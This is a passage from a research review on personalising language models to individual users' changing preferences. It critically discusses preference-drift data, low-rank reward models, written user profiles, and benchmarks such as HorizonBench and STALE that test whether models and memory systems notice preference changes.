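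Large rating changes occurred together more often than independent noise would predict. In the events that counted, an average of 2.61 ratings moved, compared with about 2.2 expected from independent noise. Some events may really have changed several preferences at once, but a few careless participants whose ratings jumped around would produce the same pattern.

The published data could help to settle this. Some planned events were cancelled or delayed, and Li and colleagues left them out of their main estimate. If large changes also followed 15% of those events, very little of the 17.5% would be due to the events that did take place. This comparison would be imperfect because a cancelled holiday can affect someone too. Participants also kept rating the same six preferences in later surveys. After a lasting change, the third rating should stay close to the second, whereas after a slip it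 should usually move back towards the first. The paper reports neither comparison.

Large, sudden changes in several preferences followed 17.5% of these events. For now, that figure is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often the events cause such changes. It also leaves out slow changes. A preference that moves by half a point every two weeks would never meet the definition, even though it would move three points over the whole study. *SPRInG* describes this kind of gradual drift in real interactions.

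The participants were also unusual. Nearly 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, almost all were under 40, and 80% were single. They rated preferences about their lives, but HorizonBench applies the resulting rate to preferences about an assistant's answers, such as whether emotional support should come as a story or a list of steps. A new job might change when someone likes to get up without changing how long they want answers to be.

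### Moods, and preferences formed on the spot

The participants also predicted their own future ratings at every remaining survey. Such predictions matter for declarative methods because someone who fills in a settings menu is in effect predicting what she will want later. Ruth chose short answers in January and had no reason to expect she would want long ones by June. Li and colleagues cite economic research from 2003 on "projection bias", the tendency to expect future tastes to be more like current ones than they turn out to be. Psychologists describe a similar pattern over longer periods, the end-of-history illusion, in which people report that they have changed a lot in the past decade but expect to change little in the next one. These comparisons often rely on memory, though, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed.

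The new dataset avoids this problem because it has predictions and later ratings from the same people. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions were, but they suggest that projection bias would make the predicted ratings flatter over time than the real ones. Random variation would have the same effect. If a person's ratings move randomly up and down around 5, her best prediction is 5 every time. Ratings that keep moving in a direction people failed to predict would be better evidence of bias.

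Some of the variation may come from temporary states, such as being tired or anxious, rather than from chance or lasting traits. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Harry and colleagues, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, as evidence that in some settings people's behaviour varies more with their state than with stable differences between them. Where this holds, a profile of what a user usually wants misses much of what matters unless it can include rules that depend on her state, as with the user who wants tea when she is sleepy.

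People may not always have a preference waiting to be measured. Slovic's 1995 psychology paper *The Construction of Preference* is a standard reference for the view that people often form preferences when someone asks for them, and that the way of asking influences the result. A person who has never thought about whether recipes should begin with a story may form an opinion only when she sees two versions side by side, and a different pair might have led her to a different opinion. If she contradicts herself a month later, it may be because she never had a settled preference, rather than because she made a mistake or changed her mind.

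Li and colleagues cite a 1977 economics paper by Stigler and Becker, which treats tastes as stable and explains apparent changes by accumulated experience. On that view, someone who comes to love opera has the same underlying tastes as before but has learned how to enjoy it. Choices can also change if people form preferences on the spot, so a record of choices may not show which view is right. The two views suggest different ways to personalise a model. If tastes are stable, the system should keep old evidence and account for what the user has learned since. If people form preferences on the spot, it should record the situation and the alternatives along with each choice, because the same person may choose differently when either changes.

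## Can a finite model represent preferences that nobody listed in advance?

A system has to store what it learns about people in a limited space. Jang and colleagues suspected that truly personal models would need training on an "infinite" number of preferences, but a model may not need to store each preference separately. It could describe an unlimited number of users by mixing a few components in different proportions, as a screen makes millions of colours from red, green and blue light. However, a user may care about something that none of the components contains, just as no mixture of those three lights gives ultraviolet.

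Researchers have tried learning the components of preferences from many people's choices. They have also given a model one user's past choices and had it infer the user's other preferences, or described the user to it in ordinary language.

### Learning the dimensions from many people's choices

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object that many methods sort people along dimensions chosen beforehand, such as demographics, personality or writing style. Their method, LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), uses a technique from recommender systems to learn the dimensions from comparisons.

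It starts from an existing reward model, which turns a prompt and an answer into 4,096 numbers called an embedding. LoRe keeps this part fixed and predicts a user's choice from the difference between two embeddings:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big((e_A - e_B)^{\top}\, V\, w_u\big)$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two answers. $V$, called the basis, is a table with K columns that all users share. Each column converts an embedding into one score, so each answer gets K scores. The weights $w_u$ set how much each score counts for user $u$. They can't be negative, and they add up to one.

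Suppose there are two columns, and answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on the first and 1 point lower on the second. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 1.7, so the model predicts an 85% chance that she will choose A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

LoRe first adjusts the basis and all existing users' weights together to make those users' recorded choices as probable as possible. Then, for a new user, it freezes the basis and fits only her weights. With ten columns, the shared table has 40,960 numbers and each person adds ten, so a few comparisons might be enough to fit a new user. Bose and colleagues chose the number of columns, between 2 and 50, by testing on data they had held back.

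They report these accuracies for new users:

| Dataset | New users | Comparisons per new user | One model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, chats with 21 language models | 643 people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM is an easy test for LoRe, because its simulated users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes people have. The PRISM result is more surprising, because there LoRe gained ten points for real people from about four comparisons each.

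That result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code formatted the chosen answer as ordinary text and the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by the missing brackets. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy on unseen comparisons from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. Private correspondence with Bose's team indicated that the bug had affected the published accuracies. It is unclear how much it affected the results on each dataset, so the experiments behind the LoRe column need to be rerun before anyone relies on it.

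### A preference outside the basis

The bug concerns the evidence for LoRe. A separate limit follows from the formula and would remain with perfect data.

Suppose the basis has two columns, one for length and one for formality. A user compares two answers that are equally long and equally formal, but only A cites its sources. Both columns then give the two answers equal scores:

$$(e_A - e_B)^{\top} V = (0,\ 0), \qquad P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(0 \cdot w_1 + 0 \cdot w_2) = \sigma(0) = 0.5$$

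The prediction is 50% whatever her weights are. Her choice doesn't improve the weights either, because fitting changes them in proportion to the differences between the column scores, which are zero. Even if she chose the sourced answer a thousand times, her estimated weights would stay the same.

Real answers rarely match so neatly, which can make the system's predictions worse. If the answers with sources are also longer, and score 2 points higher in the length column as a result, the system can fit her choices by moving all her weight to length. It then predicts an 88% chance that she will pick the longer, sourced answer. But when the choice is between a short answer with sources and a long one without, it gives the long one an 88% chance, even though she wants the short one. Ruth's system made the same mistake in March, when it treated her dislike of tables as a wish for shorter answers.

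More data from this user can't solve the problem until the basis gains columns, which depends largely on other users. LoRe gives every user equal influence when it fits the basis, so with PRISM's 643 existing users, each has about 0.16% of the influence. If many of them care about sources, a new column can capture that preference even though nobody named it, but a preference held by only one person is unlikely to get one.

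The embedding also limits which preferences the model can represent. If an answer has the same embedding with and without sources, no basis built on that embedding can distinguish the two versions. Bose and colleagues describe a variant that also retrains the earlier layers, which could restore the missing information, but they kept the embedding fixed in their experiments.

Extra columns also make it easier for the model to memorise its training data. Eldagla and colleagues tested the corrected LoRe on Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from people in five countries. With one column, it did about as well as the reward model it started from, but with five or more it was 3.2 percentage points worse on average. It reached 99.5% accuracy on the comparisons it had trained on but only 61% on new ones.

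### What people share and where they differ

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method that Eldagla and colleagues developed, splits each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The first part, $\bar{w}$, is the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's deviation from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward model for the whole population, so comparing it with the full model shows what the personal part adds. RBD also allows negative weights, so one column can serve people with opposite tastes, whereas LoRe needs a column for each taste.

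An initial experiment checked whether RBD could find personal preferences when they existed. It used 60 simulated users with different mixtures of ten traits, who chose opposite answers on 37% of the pairs. In one test, a single model for everyone predicted 52% of the choices, while each user's own model predicted 91%. With one column, LoRe scored 51%, because it had to rank the answers in the same order for everybody. RBD scored 89% with one column, and LoRe needed two columns to match it.

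The personal part did not improve predictions for real people. On Community Alignment, the full model's accuracy was 0.07 percentage points lower than the shared model's, with a spread of 0.19. A shortage of data is not an obvious explanation, because the 200 people in this test had a median of 225 comparisons each, and the 37 people with at least 250 showed no gain either. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared part alone, although the difference was within the margin of error. Fitting it to 50 comparisons did not help either. RBD found no reliable gain on PRISM, where people had a median of only 15 comparisons each.

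The shared part predicted about 67% of choices on Community Alignment, 3 points more than the original reward model, and worked equally well for people it had not trained on. Much of the apparent benefit of personalisation could therefore come from fitting a general model to the dataset.

People may differ more than these results suggest. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong, simple difference with that amount of data. They acknowledge that it could miss weaker preferences or ones that take another form. For example, no single set of weights fits a user who wants short answers while driving and long ones at home. The fixed embedding comes from a reward model trained to predict what people like in general, and it may have discarded features that matter only to a few. In Peng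 and colleagues' app study, people's reasons were consistent enough to suggest real differences in taste, so a failure to recover such differences may be due to the method.

Looking at the columns doesn't show which preferences are missing, because many different bases give the same predictions once weights can be negative. For example, columns for "long and formal" and "long but informal" could replace columns for length and formality, with the users' weights adjusted to match. RBD can therefore represent a preference that nobody named, but its individual columns have no fixed meaning.

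### Showing the model a user's past choices

A language model already has some grasp of sources, tables and sports metaphors, so a system can put a user's past comparisons in the prompt and ask the model to continue from there, instead of reducing her to weights on a fixed basis. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this using few-shot preference optimisation. This method gives the model several of a user's choices and a new question, and trains it to favour the answer that this user prefers. Training repeats this over many users, so the model learns to infer preferences in general and needs no further training for a new user.

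In an extended version, the model writes a description of the user based on her choices, then uses that description to answer the question. A separate training step rewards the model for descriptions close to the true one.

Language models invented the users, so each user has a true description. Singh and colleagues generated over a million comparisons, including choices by 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. The first descriptions had so little detail that when GPT-4o chose between two answers on a persona's behalf, its choices were nearly random, with an uncertainty of 0.64 (pure chance is 0.69). The researchers then had a model pick an answer at random whenever the description didn't determine the choice, and add a sentence to the description that would justify the same choice next time, which reduced the uncertainty to 0.13.

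This gave the personas preferences that weren't on any initial list, but made them more consistent than people are likely to be. Singh and colleagues regenerated data when users disagreed too much, because the model needs some overlap between users to apply what it learns about one to another. A person with a rare combination of tastes may therefore be unlike anyone in the training data. In a test on reviews of films and books, the method won 80% of comparisons against the unmodified model for the kinds of users it had trained on, and 74% for users between those kinds.

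For the 1,500 personas, the method won 82.6% of comparisons against the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The version with written descriptions won 90.3%, close to the 90.9% for a model given the true description. Another baseline won 72.4%. It is labelled only with the name of its training objective, but appears to be ordinary preference training without the user's choices. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from preference training itself.

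In the test on real people, 50 participants recruited online labelled some comparisons, then judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised answer to the unmodified model's answer in 68.2% of cases, and to the answer from a model trained to imitate varied answers in 72.3%. These results are well above chance and are rare evidence that training on invented users can help real ones. But the study didn't compare the personalised model with one that had received the same preference training without personalisation, so it doesn't show how much the participants' own choices contributed. Singh and colleagues call the study preliminary. It used harmless questions of the kind people ask when they want recommendations, and it didn't follow anyone over time.

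Putting a user's past choices in the prompt avoids the failure in the sources example, because the preference doesn't need a fixed column. But the choices are still ambiguous if every sourced answer the user chose was also longer. The user may have wanted sources, length or academic writing, and the model has to fall back on whatever was common among its training users.

### How much a comparison can reveal

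A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit of information. Singh and colleagues point out that N comparisons can therefore distinguish at most $2^N$ users. Four comparisons, roughly what a new PRISM user supplied, can separate at most 16 types of people, and nine can separate at most 512.

Suppose people differ on 41 two-way preferences, each independent of the others and equally likely to go either way. There are then $2^{41}$ possible combinations of preferences, or about 2.2 trillion. Forty comparisons have only half as many possible outcomes, so some users with different preferences would give identical answers. Any model therefore needs at least 41 comparisons to learn all of a user's preferences.

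The true number would be higher. A comparison gives a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and pairs that come up in ordinary use are seldom so balanced. If the system is already 90% sure what the user will choose, it can expect to learn about 0.47 bits. Slips reduce the information too. If a user slips on a fraction e of her choices, each comparison yields at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

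bits. With slips on 5% of choices, this is 0.71 bits and the minimum rises to 58 comparisons. At 10%, it is 78.

For a given level of detail, only correlations between preferences reduce the minimum number of comparisons needed. If the 41 preferences always came in five bundles, so that everyone who wanted sources also wanted formal language and no jokes, five well-chosen comparisons would be enough. A shared basis relies on such bundles, so it works worst for people who combine preferences that rarely go together.

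In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) try to make more use of these correlations. They criticise methods like LoRe for estimating each new user's weights from that user's data alone and for treating the result as exact. Their method uses each comparison to estimate a location in a space of preferences, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones, and compares the result with a set of shared preference types to find the user's weights. They report higher accuracy than LoRe on the three datasets in the table above.

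A weakness of the method, though, is that two comparisons with equal margins give the user's location half the variance of one, even if they point in opposite directions. The combined location falls between the two, which can spread the user's weights and make individual predictions more cautious, but the margin itself doesn't show whether the user has been consistent. The method is also still limited to its set of preference types.

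A sentence can give far more than one bit of information. If Ruth says "I read these aloud to my father", a model can use general knowledge about reading aloud to infer that tables, brackets and abbreviations will probably be a nuisance. The system therefore doesn't have to learn these correlations from other users' comparisons.

### Putting preferences into words

A written profile has no fixed set of columns, so it can include anything that language can describe, such as Ruth's dislike of tables. Ruth can also read and correct it. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) add in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that different models can use the same text, whereas a set of weights works only with the model it was made for.

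AlignXplore+ is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write a text profile of a user from the user's history. When asked directly for a summary, a model had produced text that was too general or focused too much on one aspect of the user. The developers therefore had a model write several summaries, each meant to help predict one of the user's later choices, without telling it what the user chose. They kept only the summaries that let a model predict the choice correctly, then merged them. After training AlignXplore+ on these examples, they trained it further with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward when its profile made the user's actual choice more probable. The same training covers updating an old profile with new interactions.

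Their results allow a comparison between written profiles and raw histories, because models of the same size and family made the predictions. An ordinary Qwen3-8B read the user's full history in one condition and only the written profile in another. The remaining condition used TALLRec, a version trained to predict choices from histories.

| Choices to predict | Raw history | Raw history, trained model | Written profile |
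|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 63.0% | 82.0% | 71.4% |
| Books | 84.1% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Films | 88.6% | 97.9% | 75.8% |
| Replies in AlignX, a dataset of conversational preferences | 59.6% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Replies in the Soups data, average of three dimensions | 42.5% | 60.7% | 82.3% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the average over their nine tests, which was 75.1% for the profiles and 70.5% for the trained model, but neither was better on every test. Profiles did much better on the two sets of conversational replies in the table, while the trained model did better with raw histories of news, books and films. The trained model also did better on PersonaMem, another test of conversational replies, scoring 64.4% against 58.1%. For films, even the untrained model scored 13 points lower when it read the profile instead of the history.

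In the Soups data, a good profile only has to recover the short phrase behind the choices, such as "concise" or "friendly". Nobody wrote down why the film viewers liked their films, and a profile such as "enjoys science fiction and suspense" leaves out much of the information in a list of titles. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that written profiles work best for preferences that somebody has already put into words.

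Profiles also carry over unevenly from one activity to another. Those based on conversational choices predicted news choices with 74.9% accuracy, but those based on news clicks predicted conversational choices with only 51.1% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Liu and colleagues had to construct these cross-activity users from existing datasets, so neither figure comes from following the same people through both activities.

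*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses written preferences to judge answers. The researchers object to fixed evaluation rules because one person may want different things in different situations, such as short answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual chat. Their generative reward model takes the current request, a sample of the user's past choices and any preferences she has stated. It then writes a description of her for this situation, derives weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. In the earlier example, it could write "cites sources" as a criterion and give it most of the weight, even though nobody had built a column for it.

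Training first teaches the model this format, then rewards it for giving the preferred answer the higher score and for writing criteria that cover the user's stated preferences, or synthetic ones if the user has stated none. A final stage adds harder cases. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

Scoring each answer several times and including similar users' criteria adds a further gain of about 3%. The final score is the average from the user's own criteria plus the average from the criteria of people with similar profiles, so the two count equally. This should make the estimate more stable for someone with little history, but it can also override an unusual preference. Suppose a sourced answer scores 8 on the user's own criteria and 5 on similar users' criteria, while an unsourced answer scores 6 and 8. The unsourced answer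 wins by 14 to 13.

### Are a few dimensions enough?

Some of the evidence favours a small model. RBD's accuracy on simulated users stopped improving at about four columns, although the users' preferences mixed ten traits. The embeddings barely distinguished many of the named qualities. By one measure, a set of eleven concepts, including helpfulness, safety and creativity, had only about three and a half independent dimensions. Adding another named quality to a list may therefore give a reward model little more to use. On the two real datasets, the shared part of RBD predicted choices as well as the full model did.

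Other results suggest that adding more detail continues to help. In the FSPO study, the personas' choices became predictable only after the researchers added many sentences, although they wrote those sentences to settle the choices they were measuring. Chow and colleagues also had to use many more policies in their mixtures than there were attributes, so a few dimensions may describe how users differ, but a model may still need many examples of how they combine.

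Some preferences also seem hard to name. Bose and colleagues note that people can find their preferences hard to articulate, and in the film results, RBD's shared direction did not closely match any of the eleven concepts that Eldagla and colleagues named. But a poor match is only weak evidence that a preference has no name, because the directions for the named concepts were unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues defined "repetition" through examples written by a language model, and when a different model wrote the examples, the new direction was weakly and negatively related to the first.

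Average accuracy can't settle the question, because a rare preference barely affects it. Suppose one user in 200 has a preference that the model can't represent, and that preference decides a fifth of her choices. If the model guesses on those, it gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy for her is 10 percentage points lower than it could be. The average over all 200 users falls by only 0.05 points, about a quarter of the spread in RBD's comparison between the personal and shared models. A model could therefore fail to represent Ruth's need for text she can read aloud without a noticeable change in its benchmark score.

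## Can current models tell that a user's preference has changed?

In June, Ruth might mention that her father looks forward to the evening readings. Someone who knew she had asked for short answers in January could guess that she now wants longer ones. Current models often miss hints like this. They also often fail to use preferences that haven't changed, so it is hard to tell how many of the missed hints are due to the change.

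### How HorizonBench hides a change

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench, first posted in April 2026, to test for this kind of inference. In one example, a user likes the assistant to discuss philosophical questions in a Socratic style. After she becomes a chief executive, she prefers direct answers organised around a framework. She tells the assistant about the job but never says she wants a different style. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should answer in the new style.

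The generator sets each simulated user's preference changes before any conversations are written. It records the user's life events and preferences, and links related preferences so that a new diet can affect which restaurants a user likes and then her plans with friends. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five preferences at once, roughly the rate in the researchers' survey of real people. A language model then writes six months of conversation based on the record. The record serves as the answer key, and the models being tested are given only the conversations.

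Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each generated 120 users. The average user's history has about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens, which Li and colleagues compare to a 400-page book. The mix of topics follows a study of AI companions, so about three-quarters of the events involve emotional support, storytelling or romance.

Each question contains a conversation that stops where the assistant should use one of the user's preferences, followed by five possible replies. One reply fits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, another reply fits the old one.

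A filter then removes any question that at least one of five models answers correctly without the history. This leaves 4,245 of the 45,006 candidates, of which 2,484 are about changed preferences and 1,761 are about unchanged ones.

### Low scores with or without a change

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

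Li and colleagues conclude that the models find the user's original preference but fail to revise it after a life event. They rely mainly on two results. When models got a question about a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 26.9% to 31.4%). Errors spread evenly over the four wrong replies would have given 25%. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones (interval 1.1 to 4.2), and all 25 models showed a drop.

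Both effects are probably real, but they are too small to explain the low scores. The models averaged 27.9% on preferences that had never changed. If they had done equally well on the changed ones, their overall average would have risen by 1.6 points.

How often models wrongly choose the outdated reply also depends on which model wrote the questions. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors on questions written by o3, but 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, both close to chance. Li and colleagues originally reported that models chose it in over a third of their errors, but that holds only for the o3 questions.

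The filter lowers all the scores. If the five filter models had picked replies independently at random, about 33% of the candidate questions would have survived, but only 9% did. The filter models must often have picked the right reply without the history, and the filter removed those questions. In many of the remaining questions, the reply that looks best on its own is probably wrong. A model that ignores the history and favours the same replies as the filter models would score close to zero, not the 20% expected from random guessing.

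This filtering could explain why so many models did worse than guessing. Li and colleagues originally attributed the low scores to models choosing outdated replies, but GPT-5 scored only 15.4% on unchanged preferences, where there is no outdated reply to choose. When they kept questions that at least three of the five filter models had failed, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed about the same, at 2.5 points, so the filter affects how hard the test looks more than the gap.

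Some rankings are also odd. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small older model, scored 32.5% overall, higher than GPT-5 at 13.5%. Haiku got 55.1% on the questions from o3 but only 23.3% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The scores may partly reflect which style of reply a model favours.

In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the relevant preference within the past two weeks, accuracy was still lower on changed preferences (25.7%) than on unchanged ones (31.4%). This suggests that the difficulty with change isn't just due to having to remember something from months ago, although only 233 of those questions involved a change.

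Making the users state their preferences more clearly barely helped either, raising average accuracy from 27.0% to 27.9% and accuracy on unchanged preferences from 28.9% to 29.0%. So even when a user states a preference plainly and never changes it, a model can still usually choose the wrong reply.

### Are the questions fair?

Part of the reason may be that the replies don't always show the preferences they are supposed to. In one published example, a restaurant owner preparing for a radio debate used to like storytelling and is now supposed to prefer step-by-step action plans. The correct reply tells her to picture the Liberty Bell and gives her a short mantra. A wrong reply, labelled "rapid-fire bullet tips", looks more like a plan because it tells her to check her posture and suggests an opening line.

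To measure this problem, Li and colleagues had two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, read 5,000 replies one at a time and say which of five preferences each reply expressed. The models' answers matched the answer key about 82% of the time.

A separate study tested whether people could infer the new preference from the life event. For each of 60 questions, three annotators saw the user's profile, her old preference and what she had said about the event, and chose which of five preferences she now had. The majority chose the answer in the key for 52 questions (86.7%), and all three did for 42.

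These annotators had an easier task than the models. They knew which preference was being tested and what it used to be, they had only one conversation to read, and they chose between descriptions of preferences instead of finished replies. The study shows that most of the changes can be inferred, but not that people would score 86.7% on the test. In two rounds with earlier versions of the generator, annotators who chose between finished replies agreed with the answer key on only 64% and 56% of questions. Li and colleagues say they have since fixed the problems those rounds exposed, such as nearly identical replies.

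Someone who inferred the preference 86.7% of the time and recognised the matching reply 82% of the time would answer about 71% of the questions correctly, if the two steps were independent. This estimate is rough, because comparing the five replies side by side could make the second step easier, but 71% may be a more realistic target than 100%.

However, unclear questions don't explain the low scores of the original 25 models, which still averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the answer key.

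### Telling the model about the change

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on 200 of the questions about changed preferences, using several versions of the input. In one, the models read the full history. In another, they read only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. A third version added a sentence in which the user explicitly states her current preference. In the last, each model read the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user, and answered from the notes.

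| What the model used | Astra: correct | Astra: outdated reply | Argon: correct | Argon: outdated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

Argon is far better than Astra at telling that a user's preference has changed, and its score of 63.5% is not far below the rough target of 71%. Removing more than 95% of the text helped neither model, so finding the right conversations isn't their main problem.

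With the full history, the outdated reply made up 41% of Astra's errors and 53% of Argon's. Both shares are well above 25% and are stronger evidence of a bias towards old preferences than the earlier models' average.

Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon. Astra gained most on the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of the new preference. Its accuracy there rose from 20.2%, no better than guessing, to 46.8%. On the other 91, where the user had also expressed the new preference in a later conversation, it rose from 35.2% to 51.6%.

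The added sentence named the new preference in the words of the answer key, so the models might have just matched the words. Li and colleagues checked this on 195 of the questions with a paraphrase that avoided those words. Astra still gained 16.9 points. Argon gained 6.7, but the confidence interval just included zero. They also tried an irrelevant sentence in which the user mentions the life event again and says she has cleared out her email inbox. It made no difference to Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so some of Argon's improvement may come from the second mention of the event.

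The experiment didn't test whether restating an unchanged preference also helps. It might, because a short reminder greatly improved GPT-4o's results on PrefEval's restaurant questions, where no preference had changed. If restating an unchanged preference also added about 22 points to Astra's score on HorizonBench, Astra's difficulty would be in using preferences from earlier conversations, whether or not they had changed. A much smaller gain would be good evidence that Astra fails to notice changes. Even with the change stated, Astra got half the questions wrong, so noticing changes can't be its only difficulty.

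### Why retrieval and memory systems keep the old preference

Many assistants search past conversations for passages related to the current request, which is called retrieval, or save short memories and search those, rather than rereading everything a user has ever said. Li and colleagues point out that retrieval can find what it was designed to find and still give the wrong answer. The new chief executive's only stated preference about philosophical discussion is her old one, so a search for her most recent statement on the subject returns it.

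*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with changes in users' circumstances. In one example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work. Months later, he says that he has broken his leg and asks how to recover. If he then asks for a commuting plan, a search for memories about commuting will find his remark about cycling but not the one about his leg, which doesn't mention commuting.

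STALE has 400 conflicts between old and new information about a user, placed in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new information are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as when a user who cycles every day breaks a leg. Chao and colleagues tested each conflict with three questions. The direct question asks whether the old information still holds. The misleading question assumes it does, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The practical question mentions neither the old nor the new information, as when the user asks for a commuting plan.

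These are the results for some of the models and memory systems, averaged over both kinds of conflict:

| | Direct question | Misleading question | Practical question | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
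| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Mem0, which builds a store of memories from past conversations, did no better overall than GPT-4o-mini alone. LightMem did best of the five existing memory systems, and Chao and colleagues examined its errors. When new information arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar memories. The outdated memory was among them 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of these as needing an update, so it usually kept both the old and new information.

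Later, when LightMem answered the direct questions, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time but ranked the old information first 88.2% of the time. Nothing marked the new information as the version to use, and LightMem got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the misleading ones wrong even when it had retrieved that information.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when it saves new information. It looks for older memories that the new information could affect, including ones on other subjects, and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. The assistant then treats only the current ones as true. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was much smaller on the practical questions, where CUPMem scored 37.5%, well below the 63.0% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored with no memory system.

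Every STALE scenario contains a conflict, so a system isn't penalised for discarding old memories too readily. In ordinary use, it would lose preferences that still hold, such as Ruth's preference for text she can read aloud. A fair test also needs cases where the old information still holds, like the unchanged preferences in HorizonBench.

Some of the conflicts are also open to interpretation. In one, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in his boot, where it has come to escape the dry heat outside. The expected conclusion is that he no longer lives in Portland, but he could be on holiday. Similarly, a broken leg doesn't stop someone from liking bicycles, so the assistant should stop suggesting them for a few weeks but keep the preference.

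Other benchmarks have found similar problems with outdated memories. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which covers periods of a week, a month and a quarter, and deducts points when an answer relies on outdated information. A test that only rewards recall would miss this error, because a system can mention the new information and still act on the old. The four language models tested often reused outdated information, and six memory systems brought only limited improvement.

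*PERMA* (2026) reports better results for memory systems. In its tests, users' preferences emerge over a series of events, and most memory systems did better than plain retrieval because they linked related conversations into one lasting picture of the user. Their performance fell when a task involved several areas of the user's life or when the evidence conflicted, as it does when a preference changes.

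Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of 35% on changing preferences and 40% on stable ones for PersonaMem-v2, a 2025 benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. As in HorizonBench, the gap is small compared with the error rate on stable preferences, which here is 60%.

### Knowing the right response and giving it

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified outdated memories when Chao and colleagues asked about them directly, but it accepted the premise of most questions that assumed those memories were still true. A similar gap appears in a study of how assistants respond when they can't be sure what a user wants.

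*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between established, uncertain and revised preferences. In its example, a user says she likes savoury food, later mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. An assistant could act on the preference it remembers, ask for more information, check whether the preference still holds, offer a range of options, or adjust to the new evidence.

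Three annotators for each of 500 dialogues, in five languages, chose which of these responses they wanted from the assistant. When the preference was established, 90.4% of choices favoured acting on it. When it was uncertain, only 8.5% did, and most of the rest were split almost equally between asking, checking and offering options. When the preference had been revised, 26.2% favoured adjusting to the new evidence, but almost as many (24.6%) favoured checking first. People evidently don't expect an assistant to switch at the first sign of change, so a system that isn't sure can reasonably ask.

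Dey and colleagues then generated conversations for 250 simulated users and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one test, the models chose from four replies, two of which were acceptable. In the other, they wrote their own replies, and other language models judged which approach dominated each one.

| Average of eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
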